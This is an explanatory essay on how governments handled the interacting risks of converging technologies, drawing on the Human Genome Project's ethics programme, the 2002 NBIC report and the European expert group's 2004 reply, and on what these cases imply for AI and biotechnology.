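# How governments handled the interacting risks of converging technologies, and what this implies for AI and biotechnology

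## Converging technologies and how their risks interact

Between about 1990 and 2015, governments in the United States and Europe expected four fields to converge: genetics, nanotechnology, computing and neuroscience. To prepare, they funded ethics programmes, passed research laws and revised safety rules. Artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology have since raised the same question of who deals with a risk that arises only because two technologies develop side by side.

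### Emerging and converging technologies

In *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015) compared the definitions in twelve earlier studies and identified five attributes of emerging technologies: radical novelty, relatively fast growth, coherence (the technology keeps a recognisable identity over time), prominent impact, and uncertainty. Novelty can come from a new use of an existing technique. Radio began as laboratory equipment for measuring electromagnetic waves and became radically novel when people used it to communicate with lighthouses that telegraph wires could not reach. Rotolo and colleagues also warn that labels such as "nanotechnology" cover techniques with different makers, difficulties and uncertainties, and that analysts might do better to treat these techniques separately.

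Converging technologies develop by using one another's tools and results. The best-known group is nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, called NBIC in a 2002 US report. Nanotechnology works with structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometres in size (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Biotechnology uses and alters living things or their parts. Information technology stores, moves and processes data, and cognitive science studies how minds perceive, learn and decide.

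Each of the converging fields draws on the others. In *Converging Technologies*, written for an expert group of the European Commission, Nordmann (2004) describes how nanotechnology gives biologists probes, sensors and new ways of imaging. Biology offers nanotechnologists the mechanisms by which cells recognise and transport molecules, and computing provides both with models of processes too complex to work out by hand. Nordmann's definition also requires that the technologies "enable each other in the pursuit of a common goal". By this definition, convergence is partly a choice, since somebody has to pick the goal.

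Other bodies have defined convergence differently. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a research and policy forum of mostly rich countries, found no agreed definition a decade later. Its *Challenges and Opportunities for Innovation through Technology* (2014) separates "converging technologies", an umbrella term that policymakers use for future promise, from "technology convergence", the cases that already exist in laboratories and firms. The distinction is useful for thinking about risk because inspectors can test a particular device but not a broad category such as NBIC.

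An automated insulin system for people with diabetes is an everyday example of converging technologies. An enzyme on a thin electrode under the skin reacts with sugar and produces a small current. A chip converts the current into a reading and sends it by radio to a controller, where software forecasts the sugar level and sets how much insulin a pump releases. Genetically modified microbes made the insulin. Each part is ordinary in its own field, but when they are combined, a programming fault can cause a wrong dose. Helbing and Ienca (2024) point out that a body containing computing devices takes on the weaknesses of computers, and they cite reports of pacemakers and neural interfaces that were vulnerable to hacking.

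### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in 1980 why governments tend to act on technologies at the wrong time. When a technology is new, they could still change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know enough, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Cars are the standard example. Millions were on the road before anyone tried to clean up their exhaust, and by then cities, jobs and habits depended on them.

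Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify three assumptions in Collingridge's argument: that a technology has an early and a late phase, that knowledge of its effects arrives late, and that outside actors such as governments have the power to control it but lose that power over time. They note that Collingridge never specified what counts as early or late. They also highlight his idea of entrenchment, in which technologies that have spread through society come to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing the rest.

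Collingridge's dilemma is too strong as a general law. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds many successes. New technologies often did harm in familiar ways. A new kind of factory, for example, still burns fuel and emits known pollutants, which regulators already know how to measure and limit. In civil aviation, engineers could not foresee every failure, but they built in several layers of protection, and a small number of competent operators learned from each incident. Nuclear power, which Collingridge regarded as the clearest case of his dilemma, has killed far fewer people than coal, according to the article.

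The same article lists the conditions under which control goes badly: a newly discovered way of causing harm, a risk that depends mostly on how people respond to an innovation, or a capability so diffuse that nobody can say where it begins and ends. Combinations of technologies often meet at least one of these conditions. They also worsen both halves of the dilemma. Early on, a technology's effects are harder to predict because they depend on which other technologies it will be combined with, and those may not exist yet. Later, the technologies become entrenched together, which makes each one harder to change.

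According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge's remedies for the difficulty of controlling technology include keeping several technical options open, preferring technologies whose errors people can correct, and managing entrenchment before it sets in. For example, a system of many small units is easier to change than a few very large plants with specialised infrastructure. These remedies don't require an accurate forecast, which makes them attractive where the interactions are unknown, but somebody must still have the authority to apply them.

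### Three forms of interaction risk

An interaction risk arises from two or more technologies together and is missed or underrated when each is assessed alone. It differs from what Nordmann calls inherited risk, a danger that a combined product takes unchanged from one of its ingredients. If a nanoparticle is toxic, a medical device containing it may be toxic too, and a specialist in nanoparticles can discover this without knowing anything about the device. Nordmann's expert group left inherited risks to the commissions already studying each field, which is reasonable but does not address interaction risks.

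Sometimes one technology makes another more capable or easier to use. Researchers have developed nanoparticles that carry medicines across the barrier between the bloodstream and the brain. Nordmann observes that the same particles could carry an incapacitating or lethal agent. A review of the agent alone would understate the danger because it would not account for the improved delivery. Similarly, according to the OECD, cheaper and faster DNA sequencing gave synthetic biologists many more biological parts to combine.

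In other cases, one technology weakens a safeguard designed for another. Airport metal detectors can find guns because guns contain metal. Nordmann's group suggested that new composite materials might allow all-plastic firearms, which would pass through metal detectors and x-ray machines undetected. In biology, suppliers of made-to-order DNA compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms. An AI model could make that comparison less reliable by designing a protein that functions like a dangerous one but has an unfamiliar sequence.

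The remaining form concerns authority. A single product may fall under several regulators, each responsible for a part, or under none. In 2004, European law treated a syringe as a medical device and its contents as a medicine, but researchers were developing delivery devices that would themselves act on the body chemically. Chemical rules tended to apply only to substances that firms produced by the ton, even though nanoparticles can be effective in tiny amounts. Overlapping authority also causes problems. The OECD's *Nanotechnology in the Context of Technology Convergence* (2014) describes compostable food packaging that combines plant-based plastic with nanoscale clay. A food authority would look at what passes from the wrapper into the food, and a waste authority would look at what the compost leaves in the soil, but neither has an obvious reason to track the clay through its whole life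 cycle.

Helbing and Ienca think such gaps are now widespread, because most rules cover either one sector, as medical device law does, or one technology. For example, they complain that safety tests for nanomaterials focus on chemical toxicity and neglect how the particles clump together or respond to radiation over long periods. Their case is strongest for devices already in use, such as pacemakers. They acknowledge that many of the applications that raise concerns about radiation are still in development, so that example shows a missing test rather than a known harm.

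Interactions can also reduce risk. For example, a virus is less dangerous if developers can produce a vaccine quickly. *Risk-sensitive innovation*, a journal article on the timing of new technologies, proposes that societies use such interactions by delaying technologies that raise risk and speeding up others that defend against them, make them safer or replace them. The proposal is modelled on climate policy, in which governments have sped up low-emission technologies to limit the damage from established ones. It would require an institution that considers all the relevant technologies together.

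### An illustration with invented numbers

Assessing technologies separately can miss much of their combined risk. Suppose the expected harm from some kind of misuse is the number of attempts in a year, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the damage from a success. If one technology doubles the number of attempts, another doubles the chance of success and a third doubles the damage, the expected harm rises eightfold. A separate assessment of each technology would find only a doubling.

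Three offices each assess one technology, holding everything else at today's level, and each correctly reports that overall risk would rise from 1 to 2. A minister who adds the three increases to the starting level gets 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, but the true total is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 because the increases multiply.

The missing 4 appears when the product is written out. If the three factors rise by *a*, *b* and *c*, then

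(1 + *a*)(1 + *b*)(1 + *c*) = 1 + *a* + *b* + *c* + *ab* + *ac* + *bc* + *abc*.

The offices supply *a*, *b* and *c*, but no office is responsible for estimating the last four terms, which describe combinations. This hardly matters for small changes, since three rises of 10 per cent give a sum of 1.3 and a product of 1.331. But three tenfold rises give a sum of 28 and a product of 1,000.

Multiplying the three results to get 8 would be correct only if the technologies act on different factors. None of the three assessments contains that information, so someone has to study the technologies together. Computer Weekly's *Unforeseen consequences of new technologies put UK at risk* reported that expert witnesses made a similar request to a House of Lords committee in January 2021. They wanted the government to examine the relationships between digital technologies and avoid the "siloisation" of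 connected problems.

Multiplying the effects of separate technologies overstates the risk when one unchanged bottleneck dominates. Suppose a harmful project has four necessary steps, and the hardest determines how many projects succeed. If new technologies double the number of projects that can get through each of the three easier steps, but only one can get through the hardest, only one will succeed, and a warning of an eightfold rise would be false. Bottlenecks can also hide a risk. If three steps are equally limiting and three technologies each double the number of projects that can get through one of them, together they double the number that succeed. But an office assessing only one of the technologies would find no change, because the other two steps would still be limiting.

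Multiplication also overstates the result when two technologies help with the same step, since a second source of instructions adds little to a good first one. A 60 per cent chance of success cannot double. A defensive technology may also cut one factor while others rise. If two factors double and a third halves, the product only doubles. Only evidence can show which of these patterns holds for a real pair of technologies.

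### Funders, advisers and regulators

Whether anyone acts on a joint assessment depends on the powers of the body that receives it. A funder, such as the US National Science Foundation, decides which research to pay for and can attach conditions to its money, but it has less influence over companies that pay for their own research. An adviser studies a question and makes recommendations but cannot compel anyone to follow them. A regulator can legally require tests, refuse permission or impose penalties. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, can keep a medicine off the market. One government department may have more than one of these roles, and a legislature can create or redirect funders, advisers and regulators.

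Advisers can take the widest view because no statute confines them to a class of product, but governments are free to ignore their advice. The OECD, for example, set up a single working party on biotechnology, nanotechnology and converging technologies. Helbing and Ienca welcome its breadth but note that it has produced no internationally binding rules. In a later chapter on technology convergence, the OECD recommends agile regulation and anticipatory governance, which means preparing for a technology's effects through foresight, public engagement and social research alongside the laboratory work.

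The main events from 1988 to 2026 involve all of these roles:

| Year | Event | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | James Watson, head of the US genome effort, promises money for research on its ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) | Funder |
| 1990 | The Human Genome Project begins, with an ELSI programme | Funder |
| 2002 | The NBIC report appears in the United States | Funder, as sponsor |
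| 2003 | The US Congress passes a nanotechnology research act | Legislature, directing funders |
| 2004 | Nordmann's expert group reports to the European Commission | Adviser |
| 2007 | The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, enters into force | Legislature and regulator |
| 2010 | The US health department issues voluntary guidance on screening DNA orders | Government department, without binding force |
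| 2014 | The OECD publishes its studies of convergence | Adviser |
| 2020 | AlphaFold, an AI system from the company DeepMind, predicts many protein structures with near-laboratory accuracy | Company |
| 2024 | The European Union's AI Act enters into force | Legislature and regulator |
| 2026 | Governments are still working out rules for AI combined with biotechnology | Legislatures, funders, advisers and regulators |

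## The ethics programme of the Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, was an international effort to map and sequence all human DNA. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, led the project with the Department of Energy (DOE), which studied how radiation affects the body. Planners expected the project to cost about $3 billion and to produce genetic tests years before treatments, so that people, and perhaps their insurers and employers, might learn of a coming illness that doctors could do little about. The history of eugenics, the attempt to improve populations by controlling who has children, added to the unease. Eugenics had led American states to sterilise people by force and had helped to inspire the Holocaust.

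### Watson's set-aside

James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and head of the NIH genome effort, responded to these worries at a press conference in October 1988. Prompted by a reporter's question, he promised 3 to 5 per cent of the project's budget for research on its ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). In *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (1996), Eric Juengst, a bioethicist who ran the resulting programme at NIH in its first years, corrects the common belief that Congress imposed the idea. The legislators who controlled the NIH budget were as surprised as the scientists. Two planning studies had already listed the ethical problems, but nobody had suggested that the project itself should fund research on them.

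A set-aside is a fixed share of a science budget reserved for studying the consequences of that science. The money grows with the science budget, and nobody has to defend it each year against spending on laboratory equipment. NIH first set aside 3 per cent of its genome budget and reached 5 per cent in 1991. In 1993 Congress passed a law requiring the NIH genome centre to spend "not less than 5 percent" of its budget on ethical and legal issues, including patents. The Energy Department joined less willingly. At a hearing in 1989 Al Gore, then a senator, pressed an official who had no comparable plan, and the department later committed 3 per cent.

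In 1997 the genome centre became the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). According to NHGRI's *A Review and Analysis of the ELSI Research Programs* (2000), the institute had spent more than $58 million on the programme by the end of fiscal year 1999, and the Energy Department about $18.2 million. These sums were large for ethics but small compared with spending on genomics. Juengst notes that the NIH programme had paid out about $10 million by 1993, as much as one genome researcher received in that year alone. NHGRI's annual spending on the programme later rose to $18.9 million in 2016 and about $23 million in 2021, when it made up 5.26 per cent of the institute's budget for outside research.

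### Grants and the working group

Most of the money went to grants, awarded on much the same terms as grants for laboratory science. NIH invited proposals on nine topics, including fairness in insurance and employment, privacy, reproductive decisions and past misuses of genetics. Scholars chose their own questions, outside specialists scored the applications, an advisory council checked the scores, and the director made the final decisions. By 1999 NIH had funded 70 research projects on bringing genetic tests into medical practice, 40 on privacy and fair use, and 18 on the ethics of genetic research itself. The Energy Department concentrated on privacy and on educating the public.

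The experts who reviewed the programme for NHGRI in 2000 thought it focused too much on narrow clinical questions. They found few economists, anthropologists or philosophers among the grant holders, and suspected that the application form was part of the reason. The form suited large teams gathering data better than a single scholar writing a book.

A joint working group advised both agencies, proposed policy and set up task forces. Nancy Wexler, a clinical psychologist, chaired it until 1995. The group's position in government was weak. Hanna (1995), a science policy consultant, points out that all its early members except Wexler were technically temporary consultants, whom the genome centre's director could dismiss at will.

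### The conflict of 1996

Francis Collins, who succeeded Watson in 1993, wanted faster practical results. He added clinicians, lay members and more genome scientists to the working group, and used part of the budget for his new genome laboratories to give it two professional staff. Lori Andrews, a law professor, took over from Wexler as chair in 1995.

*Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) describes the dispute that followed. Early in 1996 Collins vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics, the study of how genes influence behaviour. Andrews resigned in February, complaining that the genome centre was interfering with the group's budget and its public positions. She also said Collins had "begun to stack" the group by adding a genome scientist as a voting member without the group's agreement. Collins denied silencing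 anyone, but said the group's autonomy had limits because it was not a free-standing commission. Troy Duster, a sociologist who temporarily replaced Andrews, wanted the group to be independent of the centre. He also called the 95 to 5 split between genome science and its social consequences absurd, and suggested 50 to 50 instead.

On 30 April 1996 Collins and his Energy Department counterpart, Ari Patrinos, appointed outside experts to review the arrangement. The Joint NIH/DOE Committee reported in December that the working group had too broad a job and ranked too low in government to do it. One of the group's task forces was formally a subcommittee of a subcommittee of an advisory council within a single NIH centre. The committee also expressed "serious concerns" about the group's lack of resources and independence, and about the genome centre's failure to share essential information with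 it.

They recommended that a research evaluation committee of at most 12 people replace the working group and deal only with the grants. They also recommended that the NIH director coordinate ethics work on genetics across all the NIH institutes, and that the health secretary charter a separate committee on genetics and public policy, with 15 to 18 members, to advise the whole government.

The remaining members of the working group resigned in expectation of the new structure, and by 1997 the group no longer existed. In July 1997 a planning group took over reviewing grants, and Collins set up a bioethics committee for all of NIH. In June 1998 the health secretary chartered an advisory committee on genetic testing. Its successor covered genetics, health and society more broadly and lasted until 2011. National bioethics commissions took up some of the other questions.

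Dolan and colleagues set out two interpretations of the review. In the first, Collins used it to get rid of a group whose agenda had diverged from NIH's. The group had behaved almost like an independent commission, with its own task forces and proposals for legislation, whereas its successors inside the institute mostly analysed grants and suggested priorities. In the second, the review moved policy work to bodies better placed to do it.

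The second interpretation explains the reviewers' reasoning well. A House of Representatives committee had called for a separate commission in 1992, long before the quarrel, and the reviewers also criticised Collins's staff. But the first interpretation describes much of the effect. The new testing committee started with a narrower subject than the working group's, policy work within the institute passed to an office under the director, and Dolan and colleagues judge that few of the successor bodies were truly independent of NIH priorities. Boyer and McEwen, two long-serving directors of the programme, give a third account in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, attributing the review to "a routine five-year planning process". Their account omits Andrews's resignation two months before Collins appointed the reviewers, so it is hard to accept as a complete explanation.

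### Effects on law and research practice

Burke, who worked in one of the programme's research centres, suggests in *Translating “ELSI” into Policy* that researchers be judged by whether their work was cited in policy debates, whether they took part in those debates, and whether draft policies began as research. Burke argues against judging them by whether a policy changed, because policymakers have many other things to weigh. By Burke's measures, the programme's clearest success was changing how scientists treat the people who give them DNA.

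Federal research rules did not specify, for instance, whether a geneticist could recruit a patient's relatives through the patient. Scientists and patient groups raised such questions at a conference in 1991. The following year, the genome centre and the NIH office for protecting research subjects held a meeting to answer them, and in 1993 the office added a chapter on genetics to the guidebook it supplied to research ethics boards nationwide. A 1994 meeting led to a recommendation that researchers obtain fresh consent, or a formal waiver, before reusing stored tissue. Many scientists thought this too strict, but experts who reviewed the programme in 2000 found that much of what it recommended was becoming standard.

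The evidence of influence is strong here because the steps are few and documented, and because NIH could impose conditions on research it paid for. Boyer and McEwen trace the later NIH policy on sharing genomic data to the same reasoning. The evidence for that link is weaker, because people were becoming easier to identify from their DNA, which was a separate reason for stricter rules.

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers and employers from using genetic information against people. The programme's role in the law began in 1991, when the working group asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal regulator of job discrimination, to protect people with genetic risks under disability law. The commission refused at first but agreed in 1995, after negotiations that included grant holders, a Senate committee and the Justice Department.

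A task force of the working group recommended in 1993 that nobody should lose health cover because of genetic or other health information. The Clinton administration included the idea in its health reform bill. *News from the NCHGR-NIH ELSI Program* (Juengst, 1994) reported that the leading Senate bill also stopped insurers from treating a genetic predisposition as a pre-existing condition. Health reform failed, but a 1996 law on health insurance contained a similar rule.

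This is good evidence that the programme helped to shape the ideas behind the 2008 act, but weak evidence that it caused Congress to pass the act. Other groups were campaigning for the same protections. The main claims of credit also come from insiders. Boyer and McEwen ran the programme, and Dolan and colleagues work in a field that depends on its funding. The research also had not established how common genetic discrimination was. The 2000 review found few documented cases and noted criticism of the best-known study's methods.

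There is moderate evidence that the programme influenced policy on gene patents. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled against Myriad Genetics, a company with patents on two genes linked to breast cancer, holding that naturally occurring DNA cannot be patented. According to Dolan and colleagues, the programme's research informed a report by the health secretary's advisory committee, and that report became part of the evidence in the case. This shows that the research contributed to the case, but not that it swayed the judges, who were deciding a question of patent law. The contribution also came late. Congress had named patents in the 1993 law, but Boyer and McEwen say that the programme had no major influence on patent policy until after it began funding large research centres in 2004.

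### Grant programme or commission

The programme had critics from the start. One senior NIH official asked Watson why he wanted to subsidise the "vacuous pronunciamentos of self-styled 'ethicists'". Others suspected Watson of using the programme to protect the science. Hanna reports the view that the money was an "unavoidable political tax", and Andrews later recalled Watson saying that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". Andrews had left in protest, however, and people who worked closely with Watson told Hanna that his concern was genuine. His conduct supports their account, since he urged the working group to take on trials of cystic fibrosis screening and suggested that the ethics share could rise to 10 per cent.

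Hanna's own objection, which does not depend on Watson's motives, is that the programme had "no authority to affect policy" and no clear way of getting its findings to the people who had that authority. Peer review can select good research, but it cannot ensure that anyone studies the most urgent question, and only people trained to write grant applications can take part. In 1991 Congressman Bob Wise asked Bernadine Healy, the NIH director, how a recommendation for a new law would reach Congress. Healy replied that the report would be public, but that the health department would have to review any such proposal before it went to the White House. She said she knew of no such proposals so far.

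Hanna also thought the research too slow. Eight institutions began studying carrier tests for cystic fibrosis in 1992, when the tests were already entering medical practice, and she expected the results to add little to the policy debate. But an NIH panel drew on the results for national recommendations in 1997, and professional societies then prepared guidelines for doctors.

Critics also complain that speculative ethics, which studies the implications of a technology before people use it, may exaggerate unlikely harms and alarm the public. The thin evidence on discrimination gives this complaint some force. But Collingridge's dilemma makes some speculation unavoidable, since those who wait for proof of harm may act too late. Boyer and McEwen add that studies of inherited genetic enhancement, which seemed fanciful to some people in the 1990s, now inform debates about gene editing.

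Juengst agrees that the programme could not make public policy, but considers this a strength. He calls it an "un-commission", a lasting source of money for independent people who follow a science and take their findings to whoever can use them, whether a professional society, a regulator or a legislature. Commissions depend on politicians and may miss questions outside their terms of reference. Hanna's example of Congress's own bioethics committee, which broke down over abortion without issuing a report, supports his case.

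Juengst's best evidence is the work on consent, which was not on the working group's list of priorities. After the official guidance appeared, an alliance of patient groups turned it into questions for families to ask researchers. A council of journal editors, following a philosopher's arguments, condemned disguising family trees in published studies.

The un-commission worked well in these cases because researchers, ethics boards and editors could change their own practices. Insurers and employers had less reason to change theirs, so a regulator or legislature had to act. The rule on employment began with a formal statement from the working group, which is closer to the work of a commission than a grant programme. Juengst also concedes that the grants could not pay for a debate about whether the Human Genome Project deserved its money more than other uses of public funds. Dolan and colleagues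 would prefer agencies outside NIH to make national policy, but they think those agencies need this kind of research. They also think funders should state clearly who is responsible for turning it into policy.

### Genetic privacy and computing

A DNA sequence reveals far more once computers can store, search and match it, so genetic privacy is a good test of whether a programme devoted to one science can deal with risks that also depend on another.

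Researchers in the programme noticed part of the problem early. One Energy Department grant paid for a study of DNA banks that examined computer security, and another paid for a draft Genetic Privacy Act. The draft never became federal law, but it prompted state legislation. In 1995 it emerged that most of the material for the project's reference sequence came from one anonymous donor. The scientists saw little danger because the sample carried no name. Ethics researchers replied that somebody might later identify the donor, which would also expose the donor's relatives. The two agencies then worked with scientists to recruit a wider range of donors and obtain proper consent.

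Removing a donor's name from a genome sequence protects the donor only if nobody can recover the name by other means. If a donor's cousin joins an ancestry website, someone with the unnamed sequence could upload it, find the cousin as a partial match, build a family tree from public records, and use the donor's age and home town to identify the donor. Neither the sequence nor the public records would be enough alone. This is an interaction risk in which computing weakens a safeguard that biologists relied on. According to Boyer and McEwen, hardly anyone in the 1990s foresaw the ancestry testing industry, which police now use to identify suspects.

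NIH tightened access to research data, and scientists began asking donors in advance for permission to reuse their samples. But a funder's conditions apply only to the researchers it pays, not to ancestry companies or the police. Boyer and McEwen still treat it as an open question whether the programme should study DNA testing in criminal investigations and immigration. The programme's narrow focus was partly deliberate. The experts who reviewed it in 2000 advised it to stay close to genetics to avoid spreading its money and staff too thinly.

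Congress had a chance to address the privacy risks of genetics and computing together. The House committee's 1992 report came from hearings in support of a bill to create a Data Protection Board, which might have considered genetic records alongside other personal data. The bill failed, and the commission the report recommended would have dealt only with the genome project. Yet a year later the programme's insurance task force argued that the distinction between genetic and other health information was becoming indefensible. If so, a privacy law limited to genetics would leave out much of the other health information that insurers and employers could use in the same way.

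### The programme after 2003

The Energy Department closed its programme after the first human sequence was complete, but the NIH programme continued. In 2022 NHGRI was still giving it at least 5 per cent of the budget for outside research. About a fifth of the programme's spending in 2020 went on training. The programme also supports research centres that combine ethics, law and genetics, and a national centre that helps researchers share their work.

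Ethics researchers now often work inside genome projects. In the International HapMap Project, which studied genetic differences between people, they advised on which populations to include and how to name them, and they insisted on consulting the communities involved. Working inside a project lets them influence a study while scientists are still designing it, but makes it harder for them to stay independent. Boyer and McEwen leave open whether researchers in this position risk becoming "handmaidens of the science".

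Other governments adopted the set-aside. In 2001 the Dutch government reserved 4 per cent of a €189 million genomics budget for research on ethical, legal and social issues. Norway funded a single programme covering nanotechnology, biotechnology and neurotechnology. The US Congress drew on the genome model when it passed a nanotechnology law in 2003.

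## The NBIC report of 2002 and the European reply

As the Human Genome Project neared its end, two officials at the US National Science Foundation, the engineer Mihail Roco and the sociologist William Bainbridge, began to promote convergence as a research goal in its own right. Roco was the main architect of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates federal spending on nanotechnology. In December 2001 the foundation and the US Department of Commerce held a workshop on combining the four NBIC fields. Roco and Bainbridge published the proceedings in July 2002 as *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, usually known as the NBIC report.

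### The aim of improving human performance

About eighty people from government agencies, companies and universities contributed to the report. They covered six themes: the overall potential of convergence, human cognition and communication, health and physical abilities, the performance of groups and societies, national security, and the unification of science and education.

Their scientific argument is that because living cells, computer chips and manufactured materials all consist of atoms and molecules, engineers who can work at the nanoscale should be able to join parts that used to belong to separate disciplines. Roco gives the example of an artificial organ, whose designer needs nanotechnology to build it at the cellular level, biology to understand its function in the body, and computing to simulate it. Cognitive scientists would supply the knowledge to connect such devices to the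 brain. W. A. Wallace, a workshop participant, put the plan into verse, writing that whatever the cognitive scientists could think of, "the Nano people can build it", the biologists could implement it, and the computer specialists could monitor and control it.

The contributors expected direct links between brains and machines to transform factory work, driving and warfare. One proposed a new sense, the Giant UpLoad Process or GULP, which would let a person take in a whole book at once. The overview also forecast that the natural sciences, social sciences and humanities would unify around cause-and-effect explanation, and called some scholars' wish to keep their disciplines independent "self-defeating".

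According to Nordmann's *European Experiments* (2009), most of the later argument was about the summary and overview, which take up 26 of the report's 396 pages. He doubted that all eighty contributors, some of them cautious scholars, had agreed to the confident predictions in those pages. Other chapters cover the environment and cooperation in groups. Few discuss military uses openly, though Nordmann thinks many of the proposals make sense mainly for soldiers.

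### Ethics and oversight in the US proposals

Roco and Bainbridge wanted scientists, social scientists and civic organisations to address the ethical, legal and environmental consequences of convergence from the beginning. They also wanted the government to fund research on those consequences, and some government organisation to watch for harmful side effects in time to correct them. But they did not name the organisation, and their recommendations gave no task to any existing regulator. They also did not propose a set-aside like Watson's.

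Most of their recommendations concerned research and training. They asked the federal government to make converging technologies a national research priority, universities to reorganise teaching around principles common to the four fields, and companies to form new partnerships. The editors were optimistic about ethics in their overview, predicting that control over the genetics of humans, animals and crops would greatly benefit human welfare and that "widespread consensus" on the moral and legal issues would "be built in the process". They did not explain what would happen if people continued to disagree.

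Roco, the official who had done most to promote the technologies, went much further on oversight in 2008. He warned that convergence could be unstable because its tools might cause disturbances that would be hard to control afterwards, and because complex systems can behave in ways that their parts do not. He complained that governance was split by jurisdiction, product type and country. It usually dealt with a single event and its immediate cause, and overlooked secondary effects and interactions with other events. He wanted special attention to areas where regulators' responsibilities overlapped or nobody had clear jurisdiction. His account is an early and accurate description of how interaction risks escape notice.

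Roco also suggested sorting technologies by how much new governance they need. If a manufacturer adds nanoparticles to car paint, regulators can usually adapt the existing rules for paint. A new family of devices that combine nanotechnology with biology would need its own research programmes and eventually new rules and organisations. Above these two levels, he saw a need for national policies and international agreements.

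His proposals were weaker than his analysis of the risks. He suggested an international forum or a consultative group where scientists, companies, governments and civic organisations would discuss converging technologies. He generally preferred incentives, voluntary measures and self-regulation to detailed rules, and thought it better to change a risky technology than to regulate it further. Yet he also warned that countries racing for economic advantage might neglect precautions, and that a single accident could turn the public against a technology worldwide. Countries and companies in such a race are the least likely to follow voluntary advice. His proposed body would have had no binding powers, and its nearest later equivalent, the OECD working party, can also only advise.

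In 2013 Roco, Bainbridge and two co-editors published a larger study that extended convergence from the four fields to knowledge, technology and society, and proposed a national initiative to promote it. The National Science Foundation took up part of the idea in 2016, when it made convergence research one of its long-term priorities. By then convergence meant scientists from different disciplines working together on a hard problem. That definition was useful for awarding grants, but it still did not make any regulator responsible for assessing the possible effects of the combined technologies.

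### The European expert group

Mike Rogers, an official in the European Commission's foresight unit, was among the first readers of the NBIC report. In a 2003 internal note, he and his colleagues objected that the report "says nothing about the rest of the world" or about poverty. Rogers urged the Commission to develop its own approach, with a larger role for the social sciences and humanities and a broader understanding of the mind.

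The Commission set up an expert group in December 2003. Kristine Bruland, a historian of technology, chaired it, and Nordmann, a philosopher of science, drafted its report, which the group submitted in July 2004. Only seven of its roughly two dozen members had backgrounds mainly in the natural sciences or engineering. The group's role was only advisory, and its report carried a notice that its views were not necessarily the Commission's.

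The Commission's instructions to the group included the slogan "Convergence is the driver, Europe the context!", but the group did not accept that convergence drives itself. Its definition of converging technologies required a common goal, and improving human performance was only one possible goal, the one the Americans had chosen. In a foresight report for Canada's National Research Council, the goal was the health of people, food supplies and ecosystems. A Norwegian researcher suggested converging technologies for waters in which salmon thrive, which would combine genomics, environmental science and economics but not nanotechnology.

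The group objected mainly that the US agenda favoured "engineering of the mind", for instance by implanting devices in the brain. The group preferred engineering for the mind, or improving the tools and surroundings with which people think. An implant that stores facts would fit the US approach, while a better way of presenting the same facts on a screen would fit the European one. The preference was partly ethical, because if implants gave some people an advantage, others might feel pressured to have them too.

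The criticism was also scientific. The group argued that thought and emotion depend on upbringing and social life as well as on nerve cells, so engineers who work only on the physical brain may fail. It compared them to someone who builds an artificial leg with little understanding of how people walk. The group also told a story about an imaginary brain implant that gives access to large stores of information. One in twenty users never learns to operate it, another one in twenty loses access within three months, and a few suffer brain damage. A wristband that answers spoken questions has already been on sale for years, and the implant fails commercially. The story is not evidence about real implants, but it exposes an assumption shared by enthusiasts and critics, that everyone would adopt an enhancement once it worked.

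Nordmann later admitted that the contrast between an individualistic America and a socially minded Europe was stereotyped and owed much to readers who compared the two reports. The reports also shared a practical aim. The European group's first and most important recommendation was to make converging technologies a priority for European research funding.

### Risks and recommendations in the European report

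The group thought that converging technologies could cause harm even when they worked as planned. Many of these technologies would be small, hidden and spread through the surroundings, like the sensors and controls in a modern building. People who work in an office with sealed windows did not choose to give up opening them, and even the executives who commissioned the building were only making an economic decision. Consumers cannot easily refuse such a system, and voters never decide on it. The group asked who would be able to switch such a system off, and at what point.

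The group also worried about unpredictability. Some nanotechnologists hoped to obtain new properties by letting materials organise themselves. The group pointed out that a property can be truly new only if researchers do not know it in advance, and then they do not know its dangers either. Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, had already questioned whether anyone could insure nanoparticles. The group concluded that if researchers really set out to produce surprises, somebody should monitor and restrict their work.

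The clearest examples of interaction risk concerned weapons. Medical researchers were developing treatments that would release a drug only after detecting a certain DNA pattern, such as one found in cancer cells. Nordmann warned that a weapon that worked the same way might affect only people with particular genetic traits. He also described autonomous fighting robots that combined better computers with advances in AI and robotics. The group wanted the European Union to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention and seek preventive limits on military robots. It also suggested research on detecting biological agents and cyber attacks.

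Most of the group's 16 recommendations were about organising research. The group proposed a process called EuroSpecs to bring in ethical judgement before money was spent. A project on obesity, one of the group's examples, might have begun with officials publishing requirements for a solution and researchers submitting designs. Specialists would then map out the costs, time and likely obstacles for the best designs. A wider panel would compare those designs with political and regulatory alternatives, perhaps including stricter food labelling. The Commission would invite applications for funding only if scientists, ethicists and civic groups approved a design.

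The group also recommended the precautionary principle, which allows governments to act before they have proof of harm, for cases where people know what harm is possible but not how likely or severe it is. Where nobody knows even what kind of harm to expect, it said researchers would have to persuade citizens that the unknown was worth facing. If they failed, funders would choose other research.

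The recommendation closest to an office for interaction risks was a permanent "societal observatory". It would have followed research on converging technologies worldwide as it happened and commissioned comparisons of national laws. It could then have proposed European standards, especially for products developed outside the group's own programme. But it would have had no power to stop anything, and much of its core would have been social scientists and philosophers. They might have noticed a gap between two regulators, but they would have needed other specialists to estimate, for example, how much a new computing method increased a biological danger.

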